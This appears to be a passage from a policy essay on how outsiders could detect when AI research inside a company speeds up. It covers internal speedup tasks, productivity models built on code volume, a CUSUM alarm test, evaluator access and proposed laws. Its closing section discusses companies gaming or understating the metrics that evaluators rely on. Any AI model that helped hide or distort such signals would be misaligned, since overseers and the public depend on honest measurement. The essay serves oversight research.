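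Companies also have private tasks that are harder to saturate than most benchmarks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one that the company repeats for every release, in which the model must speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, but the test has stayed the same and the models were far from a fixed maximum score.

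Research judgment is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued a poor direction and had models propose a next step. A separate model, shown how each session ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time. If the two models were equally good, a difference that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. The test can track improvement from model to model, but it doesn't show that models have better judgment than people.

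### Eight times as much code

Anthropic published one internal signal months before METR's report. It reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI agents, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, which makes only a modest difference because output per person was flat until 2025.

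Kwa asked in July how much more research this implied. The calculation uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at 50%, roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable. If AI helps with nothing except code, the other work stays constant, which gives the 2.8-fold increase in output mentioned earlier.

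The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that code can replace other work to a particular degree. In reality, extra code might be almost useless without more thinking, or it might replace much of the thinking. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula, in which the elasticity of substitution sets how easily code and thinking can replace each other.

| Elasticity | Coding speedup per hour needed to explain the data | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
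|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 (easy to replace) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The answer hardly changes with how easily code can replace other work. If code can't replace other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so they can produce eight times as much only if AI makes coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for other work. If code replaces other work easily, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup per hour is enough. The answer is stable partly by luck, because these effects happen to cancel when output has risen about 7.4-fold (*e*²), which is close to eight.

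The result is much more sensitive to β, the share of time researchers spend coding. If that share were 30% instead of 50%, output would be 1.9 times the baseline, and at 70% it would be 4.3 times the baseline. The claim that output more than doubled holds only if the share is above one third.

Kwa also thought AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's central guess was about 2.5. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

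#### The disagreement within METR

Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, agreed that a doubling for a single researcher was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one metric. Rush estimated that if AI-written code is 1.5 times as long for the same job, and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is around 2.5 times. By Kwa's simple formula, research output would then be only 1.6 times as high. Rush was also less sure who counts as a contributor.

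Kwa's note gives examples of barely useful code from METR, where someone redid a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa thought that wordier code explained little of the recent growth, because most code was already AI-written when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, and output later rose to 8 times. That is a reasonable argument about length, but it doesn't address low-value code, which could easily grow as code becomes easier to produce.

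Nobody outside Anthropic can settle this without data on what the code was for, and surveys are a poor substitute. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. METR criticized the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a separate staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Such experiments, which randomly assign some tasks to be done without AI, are also getting harder to run. Developers disliked working without AI so much that METR could not repeat the trial in the same form.

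#### From researchers to the pace of progress

Even an exact figure for researchers' output would leave a large gap, because progress also depends on compute. Analysts disagree about how much faster researchers must work to double the overall pace:

| Source of the estimate | Researcher speedup needed |
|---|---|
| Formula Kwa used | 3.5 times |
| Redwood Research's guess | 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | about 8 times |
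| Anthropic's statement in April | about 40 times |

The last three rows come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Redwood Research is very skeptical of Anthropic's claim that a doubling would need a speedup roughly ten times as large as the one Anthropic observed. I would put little weight on any single row, and the main problem is the spread between rows.

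The code figures are still a useful sign of timing. Kwa's note gives three quarters of the series, and the last two columns apply Kwa's simple formulas to each quarter.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with the baseline | Researcher output | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Q2 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

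METR later dated Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025. If Anthropic had published the code figures every quarter, the public would have seen a clear rise in January 2026, ten months before METR's report. The rise would have justified asking for more data, but not claiming that progress had doubled.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can check all of these signals against each other. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that METR had started to get "employee-like access". Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators need expertise and should hold no equity in the company they assess.

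METR (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model when it is released. Regular assessments are also better for detecting capability jumps, because they cover new internal models that the company hasn't decided to release.

Access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much, as the redactions in METR's report showed. Brookings makes the same objection in *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views and tell good evaluators from lenient ones, which they can't do from a verdict alone.

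### A test that updates with each new model

Better statistics could bring some warnings forward without any new access. Most published analyses of acceleration look back over a completed series. A sequential test instead updates a running total whenever a model gets a score. One of the simplest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which factories have long used to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment:

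*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *d*ₙ − *k*)

raise an alarm when *S*ₙ ≥ *h*

Here *d*ₙ is how far the newest model scores above the old trend, and *S* starts at zero. The allowance *k* keeps small random gains from piling up, and *h* is the alarm threshold. For the ECI, a sensible allowance is 1.7 points, about half the typical scatter of 3.3 points. Here is an invented run with a threshold of 10, in which progress speeds up after the second model:

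| Model | Points above the old trend | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | +4.1 | 2.4 |
| 4 | +3.6 | 4.3 |
| 5 | +5.0 | 7.6 |
| 6 | +5.2 | 11.1 (alarm) |

None of these models is more than 5.4 points above the trend, so each one falls inside Epoch AI's range for the next record. The test raises an alarm because four in a row are high. Unlike the earlier calculation of detection times, it doesn't require the analyst to know when the change began.

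An alarm still doesn't distinguish an acceleration from a lasting jump in level. If every model after some date scored 5.8 points above the old trend, the total would pass 10 at the third model. A single outlier is less of a problem. On Anthropic's own figures, Mythos Preview would have raised the total from zero to 4.1, and Opus 4.7 would have lowered it to 3.4.

#### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The figures below use the earlier case of a doubled pace, with a new frontier model every six weeks and scores available 15 days after release. The detection times ignore random scatter, and the false-alarm rates come from a standard approximation.

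| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Model that triggers the alarm | Days after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.6 years | Third | 141 |
| 10 points | 15 years | Fourth | 183 |
| 15 points | 76 years | Fifth | 225 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 5 detects each real acceleration six weeks sooner and adds about one false alarm every three years. If real accelerations happen every two years, the lower threshold is worthwhile when the benefit of six weeks of extra warning is more than about 63% of the harm from a false alarm. An official who would respond by asking a company for data should choose the lower threshold, but one who would halt training should want much stronger evidence.

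These figures assume that analysts know the old trend and that errors are independent. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a version of Epoch AI's index with better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models, which would help analysts allow for errors that several models share.

Determining how well such a test would have worked in 2024 requires a backtest on the scores as they stood then. If trackers saved a dated copy of their data every month, including the list of benchmarks, analysts could run backtests and count the test's misses and false alarms. Saving the copies would cost almost nothing, but it wouldn't recover earlier versions that nobody kept.

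### Proposals and laws

METR has asked for information from inside companies for some time. In March 2025, it advised the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research. More recently, it proposed telling the public more about the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarizes a METR framework in which developers would share more about training and internal capabilities, including for unreleased models. Developers could share sensitive material only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

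OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan objects that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan also wants evaluators inside companies. Anthropic has proposed three public measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Brinton would go further and restrict companies to publicly released models for their own research, which would remove most of the hidden lead.

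Existing laws give the public little early warning. Risk summaries under California's SB 53 stay confidential. The EU requires detailed reports only when a model goes on the market, although developers must notify the European Commission earlier if a model passes a compute threshold. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes several proposals before the US Congress. None had become law by early December.

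| Bill | Status | Information about internal models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to providing the signals in this section, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If models needed approval before release, as under the MONITOR Act, a regulator would learn about a jump before the public could use the model, but perhaps long after the company's staff had started using it.

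Another gap in SB 53 is that it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most Claude models released in 2026 used less. As training becomes more efficient, more leading models could fall outside the definition. A threshold based on measured capability would avoid this, but a company would have to test a model before knowing whether the law applied to it.

### Trade secrets, cost and gaming

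Companies' main objection is that disclosure helps competitors. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as compute and training details, is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

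The objection that publishing helps competitors is much stronger for some signals than for others. A monthly score shows that a model has improved but doesn't reveal how. It might still encourage competitors to look for the method, but they would learn of the improvement anyway when the model is released a few months later. Explaining why progress sped up requires details of methods and experiments, which made up most of the redactions in METR's report. Companies could reasonably publish the scores and share those details only with evaluators.

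Cost is a weaker objection. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of work for one person. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take about 11 full-time people. That would cost little compared with training a frontier model, though people with the right skills and no stake in an AI company may be hard to find.

Gaming is the most serious problem, because companies have a reason to manipulate any number that has consequences for them. Code volume is especially easy to inflate. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, but any company could start doing so if regulators relied on the figure. Disclosure rules can also discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities, a drawback METR acknowledges, according to PulseAugur. Fixed tests on fixed dates would reduce that incentive, since a company could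 not avoid a bad result by choosing not to test.

When a company releases a model, anyone can test it and compare the result with the internal score the company reported months earlier. A company that understated its scores would risk being caught at every release. This check doesn't work for models that a company never releases, so evaluators with inside access would add the most there.
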